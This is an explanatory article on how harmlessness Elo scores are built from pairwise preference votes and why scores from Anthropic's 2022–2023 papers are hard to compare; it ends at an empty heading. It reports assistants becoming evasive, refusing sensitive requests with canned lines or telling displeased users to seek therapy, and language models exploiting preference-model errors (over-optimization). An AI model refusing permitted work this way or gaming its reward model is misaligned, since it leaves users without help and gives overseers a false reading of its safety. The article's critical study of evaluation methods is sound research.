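# Comparing harmlessness scores from preference-based evaluations across studies

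## How preference comparisons become a harmlessness score

A harmlessness score is a numerical rating of how well a language model avoids producing or enabling harm. Many of these scores come from comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads two responses to the same message and decides which is less harmful. A statistical procedure then turns thousands of these decisions into one rating per model, usually an Elo score, a type of rating devised for chess players. Whether harmlessness Elo scores from two papers can be meaningfully compared depends on how each paper converted decisions into scores, even though the scores appear to share a common scale.

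### Language models, feedback and red-teaming prompts

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. The text a person gives it is the prompt, and the text it writes back is the response. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model only continues the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated facts about governors, treaties and the calendar. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

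Much of that further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between responses and train another model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, they adjust the language model so that the preference model gives its responses higher scores.

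The method is older than today's chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores.

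In harmlessness comparisons, people choose between chatbot responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its data. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the company's models. Some asked for ordinary help. Others did red-teaming, trying to provoke harmful responses by, for instance, asking for help with a bank robbery or baiting the model into toxic language. A message written for this purpose is a red-teaming prompt. At each turn the worker chose between two responses, and each choice is a pairwise comparison. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the first round of collection produced 42,000 from red-teaming and 44,000 from the helpfulness task.

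Anthropic's researchers largely let workers judge harm by their own intuitions instead of giving them a definition, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of one. "Harmlessness" in such a study therefore means whatever the raters took it to mean.

### From votes to a rating

To rank models, Bai and colleagues had a worker chat with two of them at once, each supplying one response per turn, and recorded whose response the worker preferred. In the red-teaming task, workers picked the *more* harmful response, so each pick must count as a loss for the model that wrote it. "i beats j" then means that the judge found model i's response less harmful than model j's, and a higher rating means a less harmful model. Anthropic's charts follow this convention. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) labels its charts "higher is better, only differences are meaningful".

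The step from wins to ratings uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every language model i a score s_i and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance that i beats j is one half. As s_i rises further above s_j, that chance approaches 1. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are wins divided by losses. The difference s_i − s_j is the natural logarithm of the odds that i beats j.

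Researchers estimate the scores from votes by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that would have made those votes most probable. With two models the calculation is simple. If A wins 240 of 400 comparisons, the best-fitting scores give A a 60 per cent chance of winning, so they differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. With more models, the scores have to fit all the pairings at once, and no closed formula exists. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, describes the usual solution, an iteration that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929, and a faster variant. Both start from arbitrary values and correct them repeatedly until each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

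An Elo score is a Bradley-Terry score in different units. By convention, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so one Bradley-Terry unit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174, Elo points. The 60 per cent win rate above, a difference of 0.405, is therefore a lead of about 70 points. A 70 per cent win rate means odds of 7 to 3, which is a difference of 0.847 and a lead of about 147 points.

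| Win rate of A over B | Odds | Score difference | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.405 | 70 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.847 | 147 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.197 | 382 |
| 91% | 10 | 2.303 | 400 |

The formula that Bai and colleagues print for the win fraction, 1/(1 + 10^(Δ/400)), matches these figures only if Δ is the opponent's Elo score minus the model's own. Δ usually means the model's score minus its opponent's, and because the exponent has no minus sign, that reading would have the higher-rated model losing most of the time. Their charts clearly show that higher scores are better, so this is a matter of notation, but anyone who copies the formula into a spreadsheet with the usual meaning of Δ will reverse the ranking.

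In an invented example, three models are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 75 times. The best-fitting Elo scores put A 86 points above B and B 86 points above C. A's results against B alone would give a gap of only 70 points. The other 16 points come from A's 75 wins over C, because each model gets a single score and the fit has to spread the effect of those wins across both gaps. The gap between two models can therefore change with their results against a third, even when the votes between the two stay the same.

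The Bradley-Terry model simplifies the win rates more as the number of compared models grows. Ten models form 45 pairs, and it describes all 45 win rates with nine score differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses the drawbacks of this simplification, including its failure when preferences are circular, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

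### The preference model's version of the score

Preference models rest on the same formula, though what receives the score is different. In an Elo table each language model has one score. A preference model gives a score r to each response, together with the prompt it answers. It is usually a language model whose last stage outputs a single number in place of a next word. During training it sees pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other, and the training procedure lowers the quantity

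−log P(chosen beats rejected), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Minimizing this penalty is again maximum likelihood estimation, here applied to responses. The penalty is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores three units above the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores three units below. In the second case, training strongly pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's.

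Both scales come from one formula, so one unit of preference-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, a conversion that Bai and colleagues report. They call win fractions, Elo scores and preference-model scores conceptually interchangeable, but they use Elo for crowdworkers' votes and preference-model scores for the output of the trained preference model. This separation is sensible because the conversion is accurate only if the preference model is well calibrated, meaning that it predicts human choices at the right rates.

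Converting preference-model scores to Elo points works less well for averages than for single pairs. Suppose A's responses score four units higher than B's on half the prompts and the same as B's on the rest. A's average lead is two units, which converts to 347 Elo points and a predicted win rate of 88 per cent. Converting the lead on each prompt separately gives A a predicted win rate of 98 per cent on the first half and 50 per cent on the second. The overall win rate is then 74 per cent, or a lead of about 183 Elo points, so averaging the scores before converting them nearly doubles the estimated lead.

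### Why a lone score has no meaning

Adding 500 to every score in the Bradley-Terry formula changes none of the predicted win rates, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, s_i − s_j, and the additions cancel. The votes therefore cannot determine where zero lies, so researchers have to choose, and they choose differently. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) rate 116 models using general preference votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare anonymous chatbots. They set the average rating at 1000, which they call "only a reference point". *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) instead sets the first model's score at 0.

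Here are the three models of the invented example under three such choices.

| Model | Average set at 0 | Average set at 1000 | Model C set at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +86 | 1086 | 172 |
| B | 0 | 1000 | 86 |
| C | −86 | 914 | 0 |

Only the differences between Elo scores predict which responses judges will prefer, so a harmlessness score of +120 alone doesn't tell a reader how a model behaves. If the paper also reports that a named comparison model scores 0, then +120 means that judges preferred, or would be expected to prefer, the first model's responses about 67 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues show each model's win rate against one fixed model next to the Elo scores, which makes this conversion easy.

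Another drawback of setting the average at zero is that each model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool. If we remove C from the example and refit the votes between A and B, the gap is now 70 points, so A is at +35 and B is at −35. A's rating has fallen from +86 to +35 even though no response or vote has changed. Conversely, a developer who adds a few models that comply with every red-teaming prompt will raise the ratings of all the others.

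Suppose one study compares models A and B, another compares C and D, and no model appears in both. Raising the ratings of C and D by the same amount would leave the probability of the combined votes unchanged, so no statistical method can estimate the difference between A and C from these data. Fang and colleagues state the general condition that comparisons must connect all the models before a global ranking exists.

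Preference-model scores also have an arbitrary zero point. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero because the training data did not determine where zero should be. Before comparing several preference models, Bai and colleagues added an offset to each model's scores so that all the models had the same mean score on the test data.

### How much of a gap could be chance

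Rating differences are meaningful, but they are estimated from a sample of comparisons, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different result. For two evenly matched models and 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. Near 50 per cent, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the rating difference is about 17 points.

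The usual 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. A lead of 30 points after 400 comparisons is therefore compatible with no difference. A lead of 70 points has an interval from roughly 36 to 105, which excludes zero. Researchers need four times as many comparisons to halve the standard error.

The error also grows as the contest becomes more lopsided. At a 90 per cent win rate, the same 400 comparisons leave a standard error of about 29 points, because a few votes change the odds a lot when the win rate is that high. At 100 per cent the method fails, since Newman shows that a competitor who wins every game receives an infinite strength. He recommends adding a mild prior assumption that pulls extreme scores back. An undefeated model's rating therefore depends partly on that assumption.

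All these figures rest on the generous assumption that each vote is independent evidence. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of the data when the researchers picked whom to keep working with, and each conversation yielded several votes. In the extreme case where all four votes from a conversation always agree, 400 votes contain no more information than 100, and the standard error doubles to about 35 points. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing votes at random from their data with replacement, refitting the ratings, and repeating this a thousand times. They point out that this method treats votes as independent and cannot account for people who voted repeatedly. Their intervals are probably too narrow for that reason, as are most intervals of this kind.

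Even a perfect interval does not account for changes in the kind of prompts or raters, the instructions, the sampling settings or the scoring rule. It estimates only what would happen if the researchers drew more votes under the same protocol.

The treatment of ties can change the score even when the judgments are the same. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each side, while Bai and colleagues left ties and the weakest preferences out of their datasets. Suppose 400 comparisons produce 96 wins for A, 64 for B and 240 ties. If the ties are left out, A has a 60 per cent win rate and leads by 70 Elo points. If they count as half a vote for each side, A has a 54 per cent win rate and leads by 28.

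Careless raters have a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, a model that attentive raters would prefer 90 per cent of the time wins only 86 per cent of comparisons, and its lead shrinks from 382 points to about 315. A laboratory with more attentive raters would report a larger gap between the same two models, and both laboratories could report small error bars.

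Bai and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that Elo scores for one family of models were closer together than the scores of closely similar models in the company's earlier work. They attributed this mainly to no longer using top-p sampling, which restricts a model to its likelier next words. But they also said that the crowd of workers may have changed, or that the workers may have come to expect more after weeks with better models. They ran no experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

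### Three claims that a score might seem to support

Suppose a paper reports that model A's harmlessness score is 100 points above model B's. This means that, on the study's prompts and under its instructions, its raters found A's responses less harmful than B's more often than not, in about 64 per cent of direct comparisons if the Bradley-Terry model fits well. The result is subject to sampling error, and it is worth checking that the raters compared A and B directly, since the Bradley-Terry fit gives a difference even for pairs they never saw.

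Predicting that a model that beats another under one protocol would also win under a different one requires evidence that the change of protocol doesn't matter. Sometimes it clearly does. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues attribute the modest gap between two of their models to the instructions they gave their raters. A change of judges could matter too. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of the comparisons they checked, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent, so a ranking based on the researchers' votes might well have been different.

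Preference comparisons provide even less support for the claim that A is safe enough. If B answers a request for help with a bank robbery with a complete plan and A answers with half a plan, A wins the comparison, but both models have helped the robber. A would win every comparison if this pattern held. Two models that refuse every harmful request would have a score gap near zero, and so would two models that comply with every one, because judges would see little difference within either pair. A model can also get a high harmlessness rating by being unhelpful. *Constitutional AI* points out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. To decide whether A is safe enough, a developer needs to know how often it gives harmful responses to the requests it will receive in use and how bad those responses are, and then has to decide how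 much harm is tolerable. Votes on which of two responses is worse don't provide any of this, however many are collected.

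## Two Anthropic papers in 2022 and the shrinking harmlessness gap

In April and again in December 2022, Anthropic's researchers compared a helpful-only model, trained on people's preferences for helpful responses, with an HH model, trained on preferences for both helpful and harmless responses. The HH model got the higher harmlessness Elo score both times, but its lead was much smaller in December. By then the company had changed the models, the workers and the instructions, and the researchers thought the new instructions had narrowed the gap. They are probably right, at least in part, but they didn't run an experiment to check.

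### The April protocol

In April, Bai and colleagues gave red-teaming workers a page headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". A worker wrote a message, read two responses, picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation from there. Workers could therefore build on a model's first harmful response, and its behavior tended to get worse over the conversation. The researchers wanted this because they were also studying how far a determined person could push the models.

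Because workers wrote their side of the conversation live, no two pairs of models faced the same prompts. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how inventive the workers are. Both models may refuse a worker who asks outright how to break into a neighbor's house, leaving the worker little reason to prefer either one. But if the worker presents the same request as research for a crime novel, the helpful-only model alone may give usable instructions.

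The workers came in two groups. About 30 "select" workers, roughly half from the freelance site Upwork and half from Amazon's task marketplace MTurk, regularly got high-priority tasks. A second group from MTurk got mainly red-teaming tasks, on a less regular schedule, so the researchers probably knew the people who supplied harmlessness votes less well than those who supplied helpfulness votes. The researchers chose the first select workers from the 20 or so people who had produced most of the early data, based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on whether their votes agreed with other people's. They also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement, which made agreement a poor test of quality.

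The 63 per cent agreement between researchers and workers is also hard to interpret. It comes from about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about five points either way. The researchers suspected that the sample was poor, because their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Roughly two-thirds of the votes in the dataset they drew it from concerned helpfulness, so it is unclear how often they would have agreed with the workers about harmfulness alone.

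In the April paper, the researchers left the weakest preferences out of their datasets and discarded model comparisons in which the worker was unsure.

One result in the April paper, on helpfulness rather than harmlessness, suggests that a ranking can change with the prompts. In ordinary conversations, workers found the helpful-only model more helpful than the HH model. Bai and colleagues then hired professional writers to compose conversations with ideal answers, and asked workers to compare those answers with the models' responses. Workers preferred the HH model's responses to the writers' 56 per cent of the time, and the helpful-only model's 51 per cent of the time. These rates put the HH model about 35 Elo points ahead of the helpful-only model. The researchers presumed that the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations. They kept their original ranking of the two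 models and drew the writers on the chart as a wide band instead of a line.

The April scores were also closer together than Anthropic's from 2021. The researchers thought this was mainly because they had stopped using top-p sampling, which they dropped because their RLHF models gave better responses without it. A setting chosen to suit one type of model may therefore have changed the scores of another. The researchers also suggested that workers' higher expectations could have narrowed the gaps. A worker who has spent weeks with a good model may find the responses of two weaker models equally poor and choose between them almost at random. The models also differed slightly. The 2021 versions were given a long prompt of example conversations, while the 2022 versions were context-distilled, meaning they had been trained further to behave as if that prompt were there.

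### A new rule about evasive responses

April's HH model was often evasive, refusing sensitive requests without engaging with them or explaining why. Bai and colleagues saw that the data had encouraged this, since a model could probably score very well on red-teaming prompts by recognizing harmful requests and answering "I can't answer that". And because workers picked the more harmful response at each turn, the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a sophisticated refusal. At one stage the models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. The researchers wanted a model more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it.

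Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI in December, partly to achieve this. A helpful-only model first criticizes and revises its own responses according to short written principles, and developers train a new model on the revisions. A language model then follows a principle to choose the more harmless of two responses, and its choices replace people's harmlessness votes in the rest of the training. People still supply the helpfulness votes.

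The researchers trained new helpful-only and HH models and had crowdworkers compare them with the resulting constitutional model. This time they told workers to choose the response that engaged with the request over one that evaded it when both were similarly harmless. This instruction applied only to these tests, and the HH model was trained on harmlessness preferences collected earlier, so it was tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on. The constitutional model did not have this disadvantage because its developers had aimed to make it non-evasive.

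The harmlessness scores rest on 8,135 comparisons among 24 snapshots, which are copies of the models at different sizes and stages of training. The snapshots form 276 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 29 comparisons, far too few to judge any one pair. The Bradley-Terry fit gives more precise estimates by pooling results across pairs. If the comparisons were spread evenly, independent and close to 50–50, the standard error of the difference between two snapshots would be about 18 Elo points, and a gap would need to be more than about 36 points to be distinguished from chance.

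Both papers show their harmlessness Elo scores only as points on charts, so any figure for them is read from an axis. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the constitutional model a harmlessness score of about 120 and the HH model about 0. That lead corresponds to a win rate of about 67 per cent. For the HH model's lead over the helpful-only model, Bai and colleagues only compare the two charts, and say the gap is "much smaller" in December's than in April's.

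### How a rule for close calls can shrink a gap

In a hypothetical example, workers give a helpful-only model and an HH model the same 100 red-teaming prompts. On 40 of them, the helpful-only model gives a harmful response and the HH model refuses, so the HH model wins. On the other 60, both responses are harmless, but the helpful-only model explains why it won't help, while the HH model just says it can't answer.

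If the workers have no rule about evasiveness and split those 60 evenly, the HH model wins 30 of them, for a total of 70 wins and a lead of 147 Elo points. If the researchers instead tell workers to prefer the response that gives an explanation, and workers do so 80 per cent of the time, the HH model wins only 12 of the 60. Its total falls to 52 wins and its lead to 14 points, even though neither model has changed and the helpful-only model still gives harmful responses to 40 per cent of the prompts.

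The April paper's treatment of unsure votes could widen the difference further. Without a rule for choosing between the responses, workers might be unsure about half of the 60 harmless pairs. The researchers would discard those 30 comparisons, and the HH model would then win 55 of the remaining 70.

| What happens to the 60 harmless pairs | HH model's win rate | HH model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half discarded, the rest split evenly | 79% | +226 |
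| All split evenly | 70% | +147 |
| Evasive response loses 80% | 52% | +14 |
| Evasive response loses all | 40% | −70 |

The ranking reverses once the evasive response loses more than five-sixths of the harmless pairs. With a standard error of 18 points, even the 14-point lead would be too small to distinguish from chance.

The December rule was reasonable. People who ask about something painful are usually better off with a considered answer than a canned refusal, and Bai and colleagues also wanted models to be open about their reasons. But the rule extended "harmlessness", which in April had covered whatever workers considered harmful, to include how a model refused.

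### Did the instruction cause the change?

Bai and colleagues state this explanation with varying confidence. The caption to their main chart presents the instruction as the reason for the small gap. In a footnote they only "suspect" it, and in their discussion they say they believe it. The more cautious versions are easier to defend because several other things had also changed.

One difference was the worker pool, which came from Upwork and MTurk in April and from Surge AI, a data-labeling company, in December. The researchers mention this change themselves. A new pool might have different ideas about harm or write easier prompts, and either could shrink the gap.

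The models had also changed by December. Anthropic had improved its pretrained models, which are the models before any training on feedback, and now started RLHF directly from them instead of from context-distilled models, as it had in April. This second change could even have widened the gap, because the helpful-only model no longer began with some training to behave harmlessly.

The other models in the comparison could matter too, because they affect the gap between any two models in a Bradley-Terry fit. December's pool included several constitutional models. If workers often preferred these models to the HH model because the constitutional models explained their refusals, the fit could lower the HH model's score relative to the helpful-only model's, even if the votes between those two stayed the same.

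The December workers may also have found their task more confusing. April's workers picked the more harmful response, whereas the December instruction seems to ask for the better one. In early trials of such a task, Bai and colleagues found that workers were sometimes confused by having to choose the least harmful response while trying to provoke a harmful one, and often made errors as a result. Such errors pull win rates toward 50 per cent. If a fifth of the votes in the invented example were random, a 70 per cent win rate would become 66 per cent and the lead would fall from 147 to 115 points. In this case the instruction would still have caused the drop, but for a reason unrelated to evasiveness.

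An experiment with two instructions and two worker pools could separate the most important of these explanations. The researchers would keep one helpful-only model and one HH model fixed, recruit workers from both the April and the December sources, and randomly assign half of each group to the April instruction and half to the December instruction. This would give four estimates of the same gap. Here are some invented results.

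| | April instruction | December instruction |
|---|---|---|
| April worker pool | +150 | +30 |
| December worker pool | +130 | +10 |

In this table, the new instruction lowers the HH model's lead by 120 points in both pools, and the new pool lowers it by 20 points under both instructions. The researchers could therefore attribute most of the change to the instruction. If the instruction instead lowered the lead by 120 points in one pool and not at all in the other, its effect would depend on who was following it, and no single correction could convert April scores into December scores.

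With 400 independent comparisons in each of the four cells, the standard error of the instruction's average effect would be about 17 points, so an effect of 120 points would be easy to detect. The total of 1,600 comparisons is about a fifth of the number Anthropic collected for harmlessness in December. Even half of them, used to test both instructions with Surge AI workers, would have done much to settle the question.

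The researchers would also have to decide whether workers should write new conversations or judge stored ones. With stored conversations, the experiment would measure only how the instruction changes workers' judgments. In live conversations, the instruction can also change which response the conversation continues from, and therefore what workers write next. Repeating the experiment with April's two models would show how much the models had contributed.

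### When Elo falls and the harmfulness rating improves

The December paper also measures harm with an absolute harmfulness score, which doesn't involve comparing two models. In earlier red-teaming work, people had rated, from 0 to 4, how successful they were at getting a model to say something harmful. Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked red-teaming prompts, or 16,384 responses for each snapshot.

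The helpful-only model's harmlessness Elo score falls late in training, and its absolute score also shows it becoming more harmful, probably because it grows more willing to help with dangerous requests. The two measures conflict for the HH model, whose Elo score also falls late in training while its absolute score keeps improving. Stronger opponents can't explain the fall, since the researchers rated early and late snapshots together in one pool.

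The researchers suspect that the HH model became more and more evasive, which their workers were now penalizing. Another invented example shows how both measures could then be right. Suppose an early and a late snapshot of the HH model are each compared with a model that always refuses harmful requests and explains why. A harmful response gets an absolute score of 3 and always loses the comparison. A harmless response gets a score of 0 and wins half the time if it explains the refusal, but only 20 per cent of the time if it is evasive.

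| Snapshot | Harmful | Explains refusal | Evasive | Average absolute score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.60 | 34% |
| Late | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.15 | 23.5% |

The late snapshot gives a quarter as many harmful responses, so its absolute score improves from 0.60 to 0.15. But it also loses many more comparisons between harmless responses, and its Elo score falls by about 90 points. The absolute score is the better guide to how often the model causes harm, while the Elo score reflects how workers who also dislike evasion would rank the snapshots.

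The pattern fits the researchers' explanation well, since they describe no such conflict for the constitutional model, which they found to be "virtually never evasive". But it doesn't prove the explanation, because the two measures also differ in their prompts and judges. For the Elo comparisons, workers wrote prompts live and humans judged the responses, while for the absolute scores, a trained model rated responses to 64 fixed prompts. Counting the evasive responses in each HH snapshot would be a more direct test.

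Bai and colleagues warn that the absolute scores may not be well calibrated, because workers may have different personal standards for grading on a 0-to-4 scale. It is therefore risky to treat a score of 0.6, for example, as a fixed amount of harm. Miscalibration is less of a problem for the trend, since the same trained model scored every snapshot. The 64 prompts also cover only a small part of what people might ask, however many responses the researchers sample for each.

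### The same conflict in a 2023 follow-up

The two measures disagreed again a year later, this time about which of several models was the least harmful. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list. They trained three models from the same partly trained helpful-only model, with the same training prompts and the same number of steps. Only the preference model that guided the training differed:

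- The regular constitutional model learned from the usual harmlessness principles and from people's helpfulness votes.
- The humanity-plus-helpfulness model learned from the single principle and from people's helpfulness votes.
- The humanity-only model learned from the single principle alone.

The researchers again told crowdworkers to penalize evasiveness when both responses were harmless. About halfway through its training, the humanity-only model was as harmless as the regular constitutional model by Elo score. It then became somewhat evasive, and its harmlessness Elo score fell behind. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, for example, it declined to advise on such matters and recommended consulting human experts. On the absolute harmfulness score, however, it was the least harmful of the three models, and the regular constitutional model was the most harmful.

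Kundu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two measures treat evasiveness, and conclude that the measures capture distinct notions of harmfulness and need not be correlated. Their evidence is stronger than the comparison between the 2022 papers because both measures cover the same models from the same study, so changes in pretraining or the starting point can't explain the reversal. The prompts and judges still differed between the two measures, as they had in December.

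The follow-up also put the zero of the Elo scale in a new place.

| Study | What workers chose | Model at zero |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | The more harmful response | Context-distilled model |
| December 2022 | The less harmful response, with evasiveness counting against it in close calls | Constitutional model before reinforcement learning |
| Kundu and colleagues | The same as in December 2022 | Partly trained helpful-only model |

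A harmlessness score of +100 therefore means a 100-point lead over a different model in each study. Kundu and colleagues use a second zero point within the same paper. For a separate set of Elo scores, which measure traits such as a stated desire for power, they set zero at the canned response "I can't help you with that."

### What the December scores support

The ranking within the December study holds up under its stated instruction. The constitutional model led the HH model by about 120 points, far more than the 36 points that chance could plausibly produce. The lead would still be far larger than chance could plausibly produce if the votes within each conversation always agreed and the standard error were twice as large. The HH model also scored as less harmful than the helpful-only model in both the April and December 2022 papers, although the workers, instructions and model versions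 differed.

Subtracting a score in one paper from a score in the other isn't useful, because the two scales have different zero points and no model appears unchanged in both studies to connect them. Comparing the two gaps avoids the zero-point problem, but the difference between the gaps mixes the effects of the instruction, the workers and the models.

The Elo scores also don't show how much of the constitutional model's lead comes from causing less harm. Suppose that it and the HH model were equally harmless on every prompt, and that workers preferred an explanation to an evasion 80 per cent of the time. If the HH model were evasive on about 56 per cent of prompts and the two models were evenly matched on the rest, the constitutional model would win 67 per cent of comparisons, which is equivalent to its whole 120-point lead. The real models surely differed in both harmfulness and evasiveness,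 but the scores combine the two effects.

The lead also doesn't justify calling the constitutional model harmless. In their abstract, Bai and colleagues describe the result as "a harmless but nonevasive AI assistant". They showed an improvement over earlier models, but a model can improve without reaching any particular threshold of safety. "Less harmful and less evasive than our previous assistants" would have been accurate. In their introduction, they more carefully call the assistant "relatively harmless".

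Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo, which presented the work to policymakers, omits some of these qualifications. It reproduces the chart of harmlessness against helpfulness and describes the result as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the constitutional model is better on both measures. It leaves out the original caption's explanation that only differences between scores are meaningful and that workers were told to prefer less evasive responses. The memo does mention that crowdworkers often reward evasive responses and that assistants trained with the new method are significantly less evasive. A reader could easily assume that the workers behind the chart also rewarded evasion, although Anthropic had told them to prefer the less evasive response in close calls.

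## Scoring with a preference model instead of people

Anthropic's April and December 2022 papers are hard to compare partly because the company had changed its workers. A preference model avoids this problem because researchers can store it, run it on another model's responses years later, and still get the same score for the same response. It is also much cheaper than human votes, so a study can score tens of thousands of responses. But two studies get these benefits only if they use the same preference model. Even then, a language model trained to score well on that preference model may get higher scores than people's votes would justify.

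### Different zeros and different spreads

The zero point of a preference model's scores is arbitrary and can even differ from one prompt to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, even if that number differs between prompts. Suppose a preference model scores two answers to a question about explosives at −1 and −3, and two answers to a question about tax fraud at 2 and 0. The training votes can support the two-unit gap within each question, but not the conclusion that the worse tax answer is less harmful than the better explosives answer.

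If a preference model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt, the comparison between two language models that answer the same prompts is unaffected, because both averages change by the same amount. The constants can distort the comparison when people converse with each model live, since the models then face different prompts.

In practice, one network computes all the scores, so scores from different prompts are somewhat comparable. Bai and colleagues ran their preference model on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a dataset of a few thousand conversations in which harmful chatbot responses are labeled. The harmful responses got significantly lower scores, even though they answered different prompts. This supports using average scores as a rough measure of harm, but the formula doesn't guarantee that another preference model would also score harmful responses lower across prompts.

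Comparing scores from two preference models is harder. Anthropic's researchers set a common zero for their models by matching the models' average scores on held-out samples, but they acknowledged that unrelated charts in the paper may use different samples. So a score of 1 on one chart may not be equivalent to a score of 1 on another.

Scores with the same zero point can still differ in spread. Bai and colleagues scored the same language models with preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger preference models gave the language models scores that were further apart. A laboratory with a large preference model could therefore report a bigger improvement than one with a small preference model, even if both tested the same two language models.

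Researchers can avoid this problem by using ranks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for preference models, ranks the responses to each prompt because preference models can have "widely different and nonapparent score ranges". But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, standardizes the scores instead. Standardizing usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which gives every preference model's scores the same spread, but a one-unit lead then no longer corresponds to 174 Elo points or to any fixed win rate.

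### What calibration adds

If a preference model is calibrated, about 73 per cent of people should prefer a response that scores one unit above another. To check this, researchers group held-out comparisons by score difference and count how often people chose the higher-scoring response.

By this test, Anthropic's preference model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated. The one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident: workers chose the higher-scoring response more often than the scores predicted. If workers chose a response with a one-unit lead 78 per cent of the time, for example, the true gap would be 1.27 units, or about 220 Elo points. The usual conversion would give 174 points, which is a fifth too low.

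Calibration over a whole test set doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison between two language models. A preference model that gave every response the same score would give each response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of winning. If researchers shuffled the order within each pair, people would choose the first response half the time, so the preference model would be calibrated. It would still predict a tie between two language models even if people preferred one of them 80 per cent of the time.

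Calibration can also fail on responses unlike those in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less calibrated at higher scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring examples. One preference model agreed with the workers in 74 per cent of comparisons between responses from their earliest model, but in only 67 per cent of comparisons between responses from their newest RLHF models.

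The shortage was more serious for harmlessness. Earlier in the project, the researchers found that RLHF had pushed a language model's harmlessness scores into the upper tail of the scores in the red-teaming data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. The preference model therefore had few human votes to learn from in the range of the language model's best harmlessness scores.

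### Two preference models from one dataset

RLHF adjusts a language model to raise its score, whether the higher score comes from better responses or from mistakes in the preference model. Researchers call it over-optimization when the score keeps rising but the responses do not improve to match.

Bai and colleagues split a dataset of about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half. They then trained language models of seven sizes to raise the first preference model's score, and scored their responses with both preference models. The two scores agreed closely early in training. Beyond about 150,000 training samples (responses generated during RLHF), the preference model used for training gave a higher average score than the other.

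The figure of 150,000 is specific to this experiment. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were more robust, so another laboratory might see the scores diverge much earlier or later.

The second preference model also wasn't neutral, because it was trained on judgments from the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, as the first. The researchers warn that the two preference models may share failures. If both give high scores to "I can't answer that", a language model can learn to repeat it without causing their scores to diverge.

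A hypothetical example shows how much a shared failure can conceal. Suppose a preference model's score is the sum of a response's true harmlessness and an unrelated error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. A developer generates 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

| How the developer measures the improvement | Average gain |
|---|---|
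| Preference model that chose the responses | 2.50 |
| Second preference model that shares half of the first one's error variance | 1.87 |
| Second preference model with unrelated errors | 1.25 |
| True harmlessness | 1.25 |

The responses are better, but the gain measured by the preference model that chose them is twice the real gain. If the second preference model shares half of the error variance, its scores still contain half of this exaggeration.

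### Preference-model scores against workers' votes

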